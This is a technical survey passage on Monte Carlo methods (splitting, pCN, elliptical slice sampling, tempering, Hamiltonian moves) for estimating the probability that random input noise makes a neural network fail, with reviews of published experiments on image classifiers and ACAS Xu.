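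On the same network they varied the settings and compared the estimates with plain Monte Carlo for properties with p above about 10^(−6.5). Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Raising p0 from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, which was worse for rarer failures. In theory, a larger p0 should reduce the variance if sampling is perfect at each level. But a larger p0 also means more levels (about 20 instead of 6 for p = 10⁻⁶ if p0 is 0.5), and imperfect mixing can add error at each one. Varying T between 100 and 1,000 moves made little difference at p0 = 0.1, but at 0.25 and 0.5 more moves gave clearly better estimates, which fits this explanation.

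The image experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on ten test images at several noise levels ε, with N = 10,000 and p0 = 0.1, and repeated each run 30 times. On MNIST, T = 250 gave acceptable accuracy and T = 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more moves for comparable accuracy, and Webb and colleagues tried values of T up to 2,000. On both datasets, T mattered more for rarer failures.

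Doubling the moves from 1,000 for MNIST to 2,000 for CIFAR-10 is a much smaller increase than the box theory suggests. CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many dimensions, so the d² rule calls for about 15 times as many moves. Even with the best step size, 1,000 moves carry an MNIST pixel only about 3% of the way across its range, and 2,000 moves carry a CIFAR-10 pixel about 1%, so the copies stay close to the survivors they came from. The estimates can still be accurate, because a copy may only have to move a little to get a different score, and because with N = 10,000 each level starts from about 1,000 survivors, so the run doesn't depend on any few of them.

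The same test also covered a much larger image classifier, a DenseNet, which has many connections between its layers and about two million parameters. It was trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. N was only 300, the largest batch that fitted in memory, T went up to 2,000, and each estimate took five to fifteen minutes. With 300 particles, a run through six levels has a relative error of at least 40% even if every particle is independent, so a single run can give little more than the order of magnitude.

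Plain Monte Carlo could confirm these image estimates only where failures were common enough to count. It used five billion samples for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five million for the DenseNet, enough for a 10% relative error at p = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ respectively. For much rarer failures, the only evidence that the estimates are accurate is that they stabilized as T increased and varied little between runs. Both could also happen if all the runs mixed too slowly in the same way, and later tests against gradient-based kernels found that this kernel's estimates were too low.

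The cost in network runs is easy to count. With p0 = 0.1, a failure probability near 10⁻¹⁶ takes 16 levels, and the published algorithm moves all the particles after each of them, including the last. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves that makes

16 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 160 million

forward passes, or 320 million with the 2,000 moves used for CIFAR-10. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁸ for a 10% error. A program can skip the pass for candidates outside the box, which saves most of them if the step is near its best size. It can also process the particles in parallel, but the 16,000 rounds of moves have to run one after another.

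In their last experiment, Webb and colleagues estimated far smaller probabilities. They trained an MNIST network for 100 epochs with Wong and Kolter's method, which is meant to make networks provably robust, and estimated p for 50 test images at various points in the training. The stopping cutoff was e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Robustness to noise of ε = 0.2 improved during training, while robustness to ε = 0.3 began to fall after about 20 epochs. They also compared the share of images with an estimate below the cutoff to the share that Wong and Kolter's method could certify as having no failures at ε = 0.1. The first share is an upper limit on the share of truly robust images, because a run cannot find a failure where there is none. Webb and colleagues say that lowering the cutoff should bring it closer to the true share, but this holds only if the chains mix well enough to find the failures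 that do exist, since an image counts as robust if its chains get stuck before reaching a rare failure.

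## Preconditioned Crank–Nicolson moves

A random-walk step in many dimensions nearly always lengthens the vector, and the density test rejects most longer candidates. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) move shrinks the current vector before taking the random step, just enough to cancel the extra length. Every candidate then passes the density test, so the step size does not have to decrease as the number of pixels grows.

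One move from x at level L goes as follows:

1. Draw a fresh standard normal vector ξ and form the candidate y = √(1 − b²)·x + b·ξ, where the step size b lies between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on y. If s(y) ≥ L, the particle moves to y, and otherwise it stays at x.

### Why every candidate passes the density test

Suppose x is a standard normal vector and the candidate is y = √(1 − b²) x + b z, where z is independent standard normal noise. Each coordinate of y is the sum of two independent normal variables with variances 1 − b² and b², so it is normal with variance 1. The candidate is therefore exactly standard normal for any b and any number of dimensions d. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit and b = 0.1, shrinking x removes about 7.84 from its squared length, and the noise adds about 7.84 back.

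The rejection rule also requires the proposal to be reversible. The joint density of x and y is proportional to

exp(−(|x|² + |y|² − 2√(1 − b²) x·y) / (2b²)),

which stays the same when x and y trade places. The proposal is therefore reversible for the standard normal distribution, and rejecting candidates below L makes the move reversible for the level distribution.

The name comes from a method for solving differential equations. Imagine a particle that drifts towards the origin while noise pushes it around. The unadjusted Langevin step described earlier computes the drift at the starting point only, and with noise variance h = 0.4 it inflates the variance of each coordinate to 1.11. The Crank–Nicolson method averages the drift at the start and the end of the step:

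y = x − (h/4)(x + y) + √h·ξ.

Solving for y gives a pCN move with b = √h/(1 + h/4), or about 0.57 for h = 0.4, and the variance is exactly 1. Cotter and colleagues derived the proposal this way in *MCMC Methods for Functions* (2012). "Preconditioned" means the step is scaled to the covariance of the Gaussian, which makes no difference for a standard normal vector.

### One kernel in three literatures

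Statisticians used this proposal first. Papaioannou and colleagues point out that Radford Neal used it in 1998 for models based on Gaussian processes, which are random functions. It later became standard for Bayesian inverse problems, where the aim is to infer an unknown quantity, such as a material property that varies through space, from noisy measurements. Hairer, Stuart and Vollmer (2014), in *Spectral gaps for a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in infinite dimensions*, trace its use in that field to a 2008 paper by Beskos and colleagues.

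In an inverse problem, a Gaussian distribution describes what is known before the measurements, and a misfit function measures how badly a candidate fits them. *Variational Bayesian Approximation of Inverse Problems using Sparse Precision Matrices* (2021) gives the probability that a preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move from the current state x to a proposal y is accepted as min{1, exp(misfit at x − misfit at y)}. Splitting is the extreme case in which the misfit is zero above the level and infinite below it.

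Guyader and colleagues introduced the same kernel to splitting in 2011, writing the candidate as (x + s·ξ)/√(1 + s²), and Tit and colleagues credit them for it. Papaioannou and colleagues derived it again in 2015 and called it conditional sampling. They required the current and candidate vectors to be jointly Gaussian with correlation r in each coordinate, then drew the candidate given the current vector. The table shows how the notations correspond.

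| Source | Candidate | Step size b |
|---|---|---|
| Hairer and colleagues | √(1 − 2δ)·x + √(2δ)·ξ | √(2δ) |
| Guyader and colleagues, Tit and colleagues, *Moving Particles* | (x + s·ξ)/√(1 + s²) | s/√(1 + s²) |
| Papaioannou and colleagues | normal with mean r·x and standard deviation √(1 − r²) | √(1 − r²) |

The conversion matters when copying published settings. *Moving Particles* uses s = 0.3, which gives b = 0.29. The setting r = 0.8 from Papaioannou and colleagues gives b = 0.6, a step about twice as long.

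The kernel is also a limit of the coordinate-wise Metropolis algorithm that Au and Beck introduced. In *On MCMC algorithm for Subset Simulation*, Au (2016) writes each standard normal coordinate as the sum of m independent standard normal hidden variables divided by √m, and applies the coordinate-wise algorithm to those m variables. The change in the coordinate is then a sum of many small independent changes. As m grows, the central limit theorem makes the old and new values jointly Gaussian, which gives the pCN proposal.

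This limit already appeared in the linear example. When u gives equal weight to many coordinates, Au and Beck's uniform proposal produces a candidate projection with mean 0.88 times the old one and standard deviation 0.47, just as a pCN move with b = 0.47 does. The two algorithms therefore accept equally often in this case, and switching to pCN gains little apart from simplicity.

Papaioannou and colleagues also proposed a general version with a full matrix of correlations between the old and new coordinates, and stated that any such matrix would work. Au showed that the matrix must be symmetric for detailed balance to hold. For example, a rotation by 90 degrees keeps the standard normal distribution invariant but is not reversible. The matrices that Papaioannou and colleagues constructed are symmetric, so Au's correction doesn't affect their experiments.

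### From a latent Gaussian vector to a noisy image

The pCN proposal is reversible only with respect to a Gaussian distribution, so the chain moves the latent vector g. One of the maps given earlier for Gaussian, box and ball noise then turns g into the network's input.

The box map adds ε(2Φ(g) − 1) to each clean pixel. Φ(g) is uniform between 0 and 1 when g is standard normal, so the added value is uniform between −ε and ε. Tit and colleagues print Φ⁻¹ instead of Φ in this formula, which must be a misprint, since Φ⁻¹ is undefined for most values of g. The ball map uses n + 2 latent numbers for n pixels. Dividing the latent vector g by its length gives a uniform point on the unit sphere in n + 2 dimensions, and dropping the last two coordinates leaves a uniform point in the n-dimensional ball. For n = 1, this is Archimedes' theorem that parallel slices of a sphere with equal thickness have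 equal surface area.

The latent vector helps most with box noise. In the previous section, the best uniform random walk moved an MNIST pixel by at most 0.5% of its range per step, and this limit shrank in proportion to 1/d. A pCN proposal with b = 0.5 moves a pixel by about 16% of its range (root mean square), whether the image has 784 pixels or 150,528. The proposal also can't leave the box, so the edges need no special handling.

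For other input distributions, engineers use the Rosenblatt transformation if they know the joint density, or the Nataf transformation if they know only the distribution of each variable and the correlations between them. With any nonlinear map, a score that is linear in the pixels is generally not linear in the latent vector, so the failure boundary can be curved in the space where the chain moves.

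### How many moves the linear example needs

The following estimate is an original calculation, not a published result. It uses the linear score with threshold L on the projection u·x.

Near a high threshold, the normal density falls by a factor of about e^(−Le) over a distance e, so the excess of a particle above L is roughly exponential with mean 1/L. For small b, a pCN step changes the projection by about −b²L/2 + bξ, where ξ is now a single standard normal number. The particle stays above the level if its excess is larger than b²L/2 − bξ. Averaging over the exponential excess gives an acceptance probability of

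E[min{1, exp(bLξ − b²L²/2)}] = 2Φ(−bL/2).

This is the random walk's density-test formula with bL in place of σ√d, and d has disappeared.

In each of the d − 1 directions that don't affect the score, an accepted move multiplies the correlation with the starting point by √(1 − b²), and a rejected move leaves it unchanged. On average, one move therefore reduces that correlation by a fraction of about

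(b²/2) × 2Φ(−bL/2).

For a given L, this reaches its maximum of 0.66/L² at bL = 2.38, where about 23% of candidates pass. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 then takes about 3.5·L² moves (2.3/0.66 × L²), which is roughly 80 moves at L = 4.75 (p = 10⁻⁶) and 170 at L = 7.03 (p = 10⁻¹²).

Both approximations are slightly optimistic. At L = 4.75 and b = 0.5, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 23%, while numerical integration gives 19%. With exact acceptance rates and the best b for those rates, the numbers of moves rise to about 90 and 180. Particles just above the threshold also tend to have several moves rejected in a row, which raises these numbers a little further.

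By the same measure, the ordinary random walk needs about 3.5·d moves before any score test, or 2,700 for an MNIST digit. The number of moves pCN needs depends instead on how rare the failure is, and only weakly, because L² grows roughly in proportion to log(1/p).

The estimate of p in the linear example depends only on the projection u·x, which mixes much faster than the other directions. A similar calculation shows that u·x needs roughly ten moves to mix, whatever L and d are. The slower mixing in the other directions matters for real networks, where the direction that raises the score varies with x. A copy that keeps nearly the same values in the other directions may never reach the regions where the score can rise further.

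A real failure region can also be much harder to stay in than a half-space. Suppose failure in the linear example also requires the projection on a second direction to lie in a window 0.1 wide around zero. With b = 0.5, a candidate lands in the window about 8% of the time, so at L = 4.75 the acceptance rate falls from 19% to 1.5%. With three such windows, it would fall to about 0.01%. A shorter step would be accepted more often but would also move the particle less. The pCN proposal does not adapt to the shape of the region, so the half-space calculation above describes an easy case.

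### Theorems about the number of dimensions

Mathematicians have proved that pCN doesn't slow down with dimension for some targets, but their conditions exclude the hard threshold. They state the result in terms of the spectral gap, which bounds how slowly a reversible kernel can mix. If the gap is γ, the correlation between any quantity at the start and any quantity after T moves is at most (1 − γ)^T.

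Hairer and colleagues proved that the spectral gap of pCN with a fixed b stays above the same positive number for finer and finer approximations of an infinite-dimensional problem. Their proof assumes that the slope of the misfit may grow with the distance from the origin, but more slowly than any exponential. It also assumes that when a particle is far from the origin, candidates close to its shrunken position have an acceptance probability above some fixed positive number.

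They also proved the opposite for the random walk, even when there is no data and the target is Gaussian. If the squared step shrinks more slowly than 1/d, the gap vanishes faster than any power of 1/d, because the chain can't leave a region faster than it accepts candidates. If it shrinks like 1/d, the gap still falls at least as fast as 1/√d.

A hard threshold breaks the first condition because the misfit jumps from zero to infinity at the level. Kim and Rao (2026), in *Spectral Gap Inheritance for Metropolis–Hastings with Reversible Proposals*, replace the condition on slopes with a requirement that the misfit be bounded on every bounded region and quasiconvex, meaning that the inputs with a misfit below any given value form a convex set. In the linear example, the misfit is quasiconvex because the half-space is convex, but it is still not bounded because it is infinite below the level.

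One of their lemmas covers a kernel confined to a set, which is closer to what splitting does. The gap of the confined kernel is at least the gap of the free kernel minus the largest probability, over points in the set, that a proposal leaves it. For pCN with b = 0.5, the free gap is 1 − √(1 − b²), or 0.13. In the linear example at L = 4.75, a proposal from a particle right at the threshold leaves the set with probability 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

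The linear example doesn't need a general theorem, because the projection u·x follows a one-dimensional chain whose rule doesn't involve d, and the remaining directions get fresh Gaussian noise whenever that chain accepts. The same argument works if the score depends on any fixed number of directions. But a classifier for larger images is a different function from one for small images, and its score may depend on more directions, so even a theorem for hard thresholds wouldn't guarantee that the larger classifier needs no more moves.

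### Comparisons on engineering problems

Papaioannou and colleagues compared pCN with other kernels on four problems, using 1,000 particles per level, p0 = 0.1 and 500 runs per setting. On the linear example, estimates from pCN with b = 0.6 varied less between runs than those from the coordinate-wise algorithm in low dimensions, and about as much above five dimensions. An adaptive version, which adjusts b during the run to keep the acceptance rate near 0.44, gave the least variable estimates in 100 dimensions, and its advantage was larger for rarer failures.

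The fixed version's acceptance rate explains why. With b = 0.6, numerical integration gives rates of 56%, 38% and 26% at the first three thresholds (1.28, 2.33 and 3.09), but only 14% at L = 4.26 and 2% at L = 6.71. A fixed b of 0.6 is therefore reasonable for p = 10⁻⁴ but poor for p = 10⁻¹². The target of 44% is higher than the 23% calculated above, probably because Papaioannou and colleagues measured how quickly the pass/fail results along a chain become independent, and in the linear example those results depend only on the projection.

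Their second problem tests the algorithms on a curved failure boundary, since a latent map can introduce curvature. Failure occurs when the sum of 100 exponential variables is too large in one version and too small in the other, and the boundary bends in opposite directions. The adaptive kernel performed equally well on both versions and outperformed the fixed kernel and the coordinate-wise algorithm.

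The third problem adds a quadratic term in two of the 100 coordinates to the linear score, with curvature 1, 5 or 10. At high curvature, these two coordinates dominate the score, and a version that gives each coordinate its own b, based on its spread among the survivors, did better than one with a common b. The survivors vary little in the two coordinates, so these get short steps while the others move almost freely.

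In the last problem, 200 Gaussian variables describe a material property along a line, and the score comes from solving a differential equation. The adaptive kernel again performed best. The coordinate-wise algorithm with a normal proposal of standard deviation 1 did badly when failures were rare.

These results are encouraging for problems with up to 200 dimensions and fairly smooth boundaries. However, an image classifier's boundary may be more irregular than those in the four test problems, and a photograph has far more dimensions.

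### The Last Particle algorithm on neural networks

Tit and colleagues applied the kernel to networks in 2021 with the Last Particle algorithm, which replaces only the lowest-scoring particle at each step. They used the algorithm to decide whether p is below a critical value p_c.

The test relies on a theorem by Guyader and colleagues. If every replacement is an independent draw from the level distribution, each step raises the logarithm of 1/P(s(X) ≥ L) by an exponential random amount with mean 1/N. The number of steps before failure then has a Poisson distribution with mean about N·ln(1/p). Tit and colleagues choose a maximum number of steps m so that a network with p = p_c would have only a small chance, such as 1%, of surviving all m steps. The test certifies the network if the run completes m steps without a failure, and stops early without certifying it if the run finds one.

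With N = 2 and a 1% error rate, m is 64 for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and 167 for p_c = 10⁻³⁰. At 50 moves per step, the test for 10⁻¹⁰ takes at most 3,200 network runs. The claimed saving of four orders of magnitude over Webb and colleagues compares network runs per step. A full run of their method with 1,000 particles, 1,000 moves and p0 = 0.1 reaches 10⁻¹⁰ in only ten levels, so it uses ten million network runs. The saving over a full run is therefore closer to a factor of 3,000. Cutting the moves from 1,000 to 50 accounts for a factor of 20, and most of the rest comes from using two particles.

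Tit and colleagues first tested Last Particle on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Testing five properties per network gave 225 cases. They used N = 2, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared the decisions with those of a complete formal verifier from the ERAN toolset. Last Particle certified all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe and found failures in 103 of the 112 that the verifier did not certify. It also decided the six cases that the verifier left unresolved, and it was faster than the verifier on four of the five properties.

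It wrongly certified the other nine cases and made the same decisions in all ten runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the errors to a p_c that was still too high. This explanation is hard to accept for ordinary failure regions because the networks have only five inputs. A roughly cube-shaped region with a relative volume of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have sides of about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, finer than single-precision arithmetic can normally resolve. The regions may be extremely thin, or the chains may have missed larger ones in every run.

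The second test used four MNIST networks with uniform noise, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻³⁵. It compared the results with those of DeepPoly, a formal method that never certifies an image that can fail but often can't certify a safe one.

| Noise level ε | DeepPoly certifies | Time | Last Particle certifies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 5.7 s | 99% | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 5.9 s | 97% | 1.0 s |
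| 0.06 | 28% | 8.1 s | 93% | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 8.8 s | 85% | 1.0 s |

The share of images with no failing input lies between the two columns of percentages, because the run found a failing input for every image that Last Particle doesn't certify. At ε = 0.1 the range is 22% to 85%, so the comparison gives little information about how many of the certificates are correct.

The last test used 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, with 20 moves and p_c = 10⁻¹⁵. As ε rose from 0.02 to 0.06, the certified share fell from 71% to 50% for MobileNet and from 81% to 59% for ResNet50. Each image took 1,000 to 1,600 network runs on average, or 15 to 34 seconds. Plain Monte Carlo with that many runs could not distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ from zero. The test shows that the method is fast enough for large networks, but it doesn't establish the method's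 accuracy because there was no exact answer to compare with.

The linear example suggests that these runs used few moves. At L = 7.94, where p = 10⁻¹⁵, 20 moves at the best step size leave a correlation of about 0.8 in each direction that doesn't affect the score. For the MNIST and ACAS Xu settings, 40 moves at the final level leave correlations of 0.84 and 0.89. These correlations would do no harm if the score were nearly linear, since the projection needs only about ten moves. On a more complicated network, the replacements may be far from the independent draws that the theorem assumes.

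Using two particles makes the problem worse, because the replacement always starts from the one particle that remains. *Moving Particles* recommends at least ten particles. It also warns against starting a replacement from a descendant of the particle being replaced, but with two particles there is often no other choice.

### Elliptical slice sampling

Elliptical slice sampling, which Iain Murray, Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2010, removes the step size from pCN. For a given x and ξ, the points

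x(θ) = x·cos θ + ξ·sin θ

form an ellipse through x, and the pCN candidate with b = sin θ is one of them. The algorithm picks the angle by trial and error:

1. Draw ξ, then draw θ uniformly between 0 and 2π. Set the bracket of allowed angles to run from θ − 2π to θ.
2. Run the network on x(θ). If the score is at least L, move there and stop.
3. Otherwise, shorten the bracket by moving one end to θ, the upper end if θ is positive and the lower end if it is negative. Draw a new θ uniformly from the bracket and go back to step 2.

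The bracket always contains the current position, θ = 0, which is known to lie above the level. Because the bracket shrinks toward this point, the particle moves every time unless it sits on an isolated point. Each failed angle narrows the next draw, and the same failed points would narrow the bracket equally on the way back from the new position. The two directions therefore have equal probability and detailed balance holds, unlike in other kernels where redrawing breaks invariance.

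Each trial takes one network run. In the linear example, the part of the ellipse above the level is a single arc, and the same exponential approximation gives about 4.8 trials per move at L = 4.75 and 5.5 at L = 7.03. Reducing the correlation in the other directions to 0.1 takes about 2.3·L² moves, or around 250 network runs per particle for p = 10⁻⁶ and 630 for p = 10⁻¹². This is about three times as many as pCN needs with the best step size.

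Elliptical slice sampling needs no tuning, and it adapts the step to each particle's position while remaining valid. In a narrow region, the bracket shrinks until a candidate fits, whereas pCN with a badly chosen b might reject every candidate. The particle may still move only a short way, because the direction of the ellipse, like that of a pCN step, is chosen without regard to the shape of the region. Particles also need different numbers of trials, so when a graphics processor runs them in one batch, some finish early and leave it partly idle.

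## Langevin and Hamiltonian moves that use the network's gradient

A pCN step picks its direction at random, and in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that raises the score. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can supply a better direction by computing the gradient ∇s(x), the vector of the score's derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. In the linear example, ∇s equals u everywhere, so computing the gradient once gives the only direction that affects the score.

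### Why a hard threshold hides the gradient

Langevin and Hamiltonian moves follow the gradient of the log density of their target. For a latent Gaussian vector x, the log density of the level distribution is −|x|²/2 plus a constant where the score is above the level, and minus infinity where it is below. The gradient doesn't exist at the level itself. Above the level it is −x for every network, so it doesn't depend on the gradient of the score.

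The remaining gradient pushes particles back toward the level they must stay above. In the linear example at L = 4.26, a Langevin step first shifts a particle's position along u from 4.46 to about 4.37, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shift lowers the chance of staying above the level from 84% to 71%.

Such a kernel can still be useful when the input distribution isn't Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a random text makes a small language model rank a given rare token first. Because text is discrete, they instead move the model's activations just before the output layer, a vector of 512 numbers. They fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, to each rescaled coordinate. They keep the hard threshold and use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin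 algorithm (MALA), which follows each Langevin step with a Metropolis–Hastings test. The drift comes only from the fitted distribution and keeps particles among typical activations, while the rising levels move them toward the rare event. In their tuning runs, the best random-walk settings had a median loss 2.1 times that of the best MALA settings, despite taking twice as many steps. They did not compare MALA with pCN, which is not reversible for a Student-t distribution without a correction.

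To use the gradient of the score, a sampler can either soften the threshold or let particles bounce off it.

### Tempering

Tempering replaces the threshold with a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. Tit and colleagues used it in 2023 for what they believe was the first gradient-based estimator of a network's robustness to random noise. Their penalty is

V(x) = max(0, −s(x)),

which is zero for failing inputs. The inverse temperature β sets its strength, and the tempered distribution has density

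π_β(x) = f(x)·exp(−βV(x)) / Z_β, with Z_β = E[exp(−βV(X))],

where X follows the input distribution. At β = 0 this is the input distribution itself, and Z_0 = 1. As β goes to infinity, the factor exp(−βV(x)) tends to zero for every safe input and stays at 1 for every failing one, so Z_β tends to P(s(X) ≥ 0), which is the failure probability p.

The run reaches a large β in stages. For two inverse temperatures β < β′, splitting the exponential gives

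Z_β′ = E[exp(−(β′ − β)V(X))·exp(−βV(X))] = Z_β × E_β[exp(−(β′ − β)V(X))],

where E_β is the average over π_β. Each stage therefore multiplies the estimate by an average over the current particles, just as a splitting level multiplies it by a survival fraction.

In practice β can stay finite. Failing inputs have no penalty, so they make up a share p/Z_β of the tempered distribution. Once enough particles fail, the run multiplies its estimate of Z_β by the share that fail and stops. In the linear example, both quantities have exact values:

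Z_β = Φ(−τ) + exp(β²/2 − βτ)·Φ(τ − β).

For τ = 4.75 this gives the following values, and the product of the last two columns is always p, about 10⁻⁶.

| β | Z_β | Share of particles that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.18% |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3% |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 52% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 76% |

Below τ, the projection u·x follows a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation 1, truncated at τ. Raising β moves these particles towards the failure boundary, but they can still move back.

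One stage of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Choose the next β′ and give each particle the weight w = exp(−(β′ − β)V(x)).
2. Multiply the estimate by the average weight.
3. Let each particle survive with probability w divided by the largest weight, and replace the others with copies of random survivors.
4. Move every particle T times with a kernel that leaves π_β′ invariant.

Tit and colleagues choose β′ so that the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², equals a fraction α of N. They found that α between 0.8 and 0.95 balanced speed and accuracy well, but they had no theory for choosing α and recommend tuning it for each architecture. In the linear example, α = 0.95 raises β by about 0.23 per stage, so reaching β = 4.75 takes around 21 stages, compared with six levels for splitting with p0 = 0.1. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased doesn't cover a schedule chosen from the particles themselves.

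Other smooth penalties also work. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) uses the square of a smoothed score, and one of its two estimators again multiplies a normalising constant by the share of failures.

### Hamiltonian motion under a standard normal

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a particle as a ball rolling over a landscape. The potential energy U(x) is minus the log density, so probable regions are valleys. Each move draws a fresh velocity v from the standard normal distribution and lets the ball roll for a time t, during which the total energy

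H(x, v) = U(x) + |v|²/2

stays constant. For a standard normal target, U(x) = |x|²/2 and the force is −x, so the equations of motion are dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x. Their solution is

x(t) = x·cos t + v·sin t.

This is the ellipse from elliptical slice sampling, and for t up to π/2 its end point is a pCN proposal with b = sin t. HMC with this motion and a hard accept-or-reject test at the level is therefore the same as pCN. Gradients help only when the dynamics include the score.

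Wang, Broccardo and Song (2017) note in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* that their rejection version is analogous to Papaioannou and colleagues' sampler. They also tried partial velocity refreshment, which keeps part of the old velocity so that successive moves continue in a similar direction. This helped a sampler with short steps explore a two-dimensional normal distribution, but the results for subset simulation were inconclusive.

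### Bouncing off the threshold

Their second version lets the score into the dynamics without softening the threshold. If a trajectory ends below the level, the algorithm goes back and finds the time at which it first hit the boundary. At that point it reflects the velocity like light off a mirror,

v → v − 2(v·n)n, where n = ∇s/|∇s|,

and the particle travels on for the remaining time. If it still ends below the level, the move is a rejection. Finding the time of the hit takes several runs of the model, by Newton's method, which uses gradients, or by the secant method, which uses only scores.

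When the hitting time and normal direction are exact, the bounce preserves energy and reversing the velocity retraces the path, so detailed balance holds. The reversed path can miss the starting point if they are approximate, because it may hit the boundary at a slightly different place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the algorithm approximate, though they saw no bias.

They tested the kernels on the linear example in 100 dimensions, with 1,000 particles per level and p0 = 0.1, and repeated each setting 500 times. Each entry gives the relative error, followed by the average number of model runs.

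| τ | Exact p | Coordinate-wise Metropolis | Rejection (pCN) | Bounce, Newton | Bounce, exact hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 27%, 2,944 | 25%, 2,908 | 19%, 7,033 | 17%, 2,836 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 40%, 4,600 | 35%, 4,600 | 25%, 16,309 | 21%, 4,600 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 62%, 6,418 | 43%, 6,403 | 29%, 25,414 | 28%, 6,400 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 68%, 8,754 | 52%, 8,668 | 37%, 37,266 | 35%, 8,731 |

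Bouncing gives the smallest error per particle but uses up to four times as many runs. Because the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, Newton bouncing needs about twice as many as rejection for the same accuracy from τ = 4 upwards, not counting its gradient evaluations. If finding the hitting time took no runs, bouncing would need less than half as many as rejection. Wang and colleagues conclude that bouncing is unattractive for general problems but promising where a simple formula replaces the model. Rejection's advantage over coordinate-wise Metropolis is probably partly due to tuning, because rejection adapted its step size during the simulation while coordinate-wise Metropolis kept its step size fixed.

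The secant version had almost the same errors as the Newton version here (24% against 25% at τ = 4), although it uses no gradient. It takes n from the last two trial points on the trajectory, so n points roughly along the motion and the particle bounces back the way it came. In the linear example, the projection u·x then follows the same path as it would under a proper reflection, and only this projection affects the score. The gradient helped when the boundary was curved. With a strong quadratic term in two of the 100 coordinates and p near 5 × 10⁻⁶, the relative error was 31% with Newton, 38% with the secant method and 56% with rejection. The extra runs still cancelled the gain over rejection.

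For non-Gaussian inputs, the same paper simulates the motion numerically, using the gradient of the input density. The small simulation steps don't require running the model, so they add little computation. In a two-dimensional test with a narrow, banana-shaped input distribution, this version estimated a probability of 1.36 × 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 46%, while ordinary Metropolis with a fixed step gave no meaningful estimates below about 2 × 10⁻³. The numerical simulation is unnecessary when a latent Gaussian map exists.

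### One HMC move on a tempered distribution

With tempering, the potential energy for a latent Gaussian vector is U(x) = |x|²/2 + βV(x), and its gradient is

∇U(x) = x − β∇s(x) where s(x) < 0, and x where s(x) > 0.

The force on a safe input therefore has two parts, one towards the origin and one towards failure. The motion no longer has an exact formula for a general network, so the program follows it in small time steps of length η:

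1. Draw a standard normal velocity v.
2. Change the velocity by half a step: v ← v − (η/2)∇U(x).
3. Move the particle: x ← x + ηv.
4. Change the velocity by another half step, using the gradient at the new position: v ← v − (η/2)∇U(x).
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until they have run J times.
6. Accept the final position x* with probability min{1, exp(H(x, v) − H(x*, v*))}, where x and v are the values before line 2 first ran and v* is the final velocity. Otherwise return to x.

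Lines 2 to 4 conserve energy only approximately, and line 6 corrects for the error. The correction is this simple for two reasons. Each line changes only the position or only the velocity, by an amount that depends on the other, so the map preserves volume. Reversing the final velocity and running the same lines again also leads exactly back to the start.

MALA is the case J = 1, where the candidate is

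x* = x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + ηv.

This is a Langevin step with noise variance η², and line 6 is its Metropolis–Hastings test.

In the linear example with τ = 4.75, β = 4 and η = 0.5, a particle at u·x = 3 might have a velocity of 0.5 along u. The gradient of U along u is 3 − 4 = −1, because the push towards failure is stronger than the pull towards the origin. The first half step raises the velocity to 0.75, the particle moves to 3.375, and the gradient there is −0.625. The second half step raises the velocity to 0.906. The energy along u falls from 4 × 1.75 + 3²/2 + 0.5²/2 = 11.625 to 11.606, so the algorithm would certainly accept the move if this were the only direction.

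### How the step depends on the dimension

The other d − 1 directions also contribute to the energy error. In each of them the force is −x, and the error from the scheme is (η²/8)(x*² − x²). These errors are small, but they add up. For one MALA step they give an acceptance rate of about

2Φ(−η³√d/8).

With η = 0.5, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 66% for the MNIST digit and about 10⁻⁹ for the 224 by 224 colour image. To keep the rate steady, η must shrink in proportion to d^(−1/6). Parulekar and Liu aim for a 57% acceptance rate, citing a 1998 result by Roberts and Rosenthal. At that rate, η is about 0.54 for the digit and 0.23 for the colour image. The best random-walk steps were 0.085 and 0.006, so MALA's step size shrinks much less as the dimension grows.

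When a move has several steps, their errors partly cancel. For a trajectory of a quarter turn, the acceptance rate is about 2Φ(−η²√d/8), so η must shrink in proportion to d^(−1/4) to keep the rate constant as d grows. Keeping the rate near 65% takes four or five gradients per move for the digit and about 16 for the colour image.

None of this error comes from the network. It arises because the scheme approximates the motion under the Gaussian, for which an exact formula exists. A version built on pCN uses that formula and applies only the push from the score in steps:

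1. v ← v + (η/2)β∇s(x), if s(x) < 0.
2. Replace x with x·cos η + v·sin η, and v with v·cos η − x·sin η, using the old values on both right-hand sides.
3. v ← v + (η/2)β∇s(x), if s(x) < 0 at the new position.

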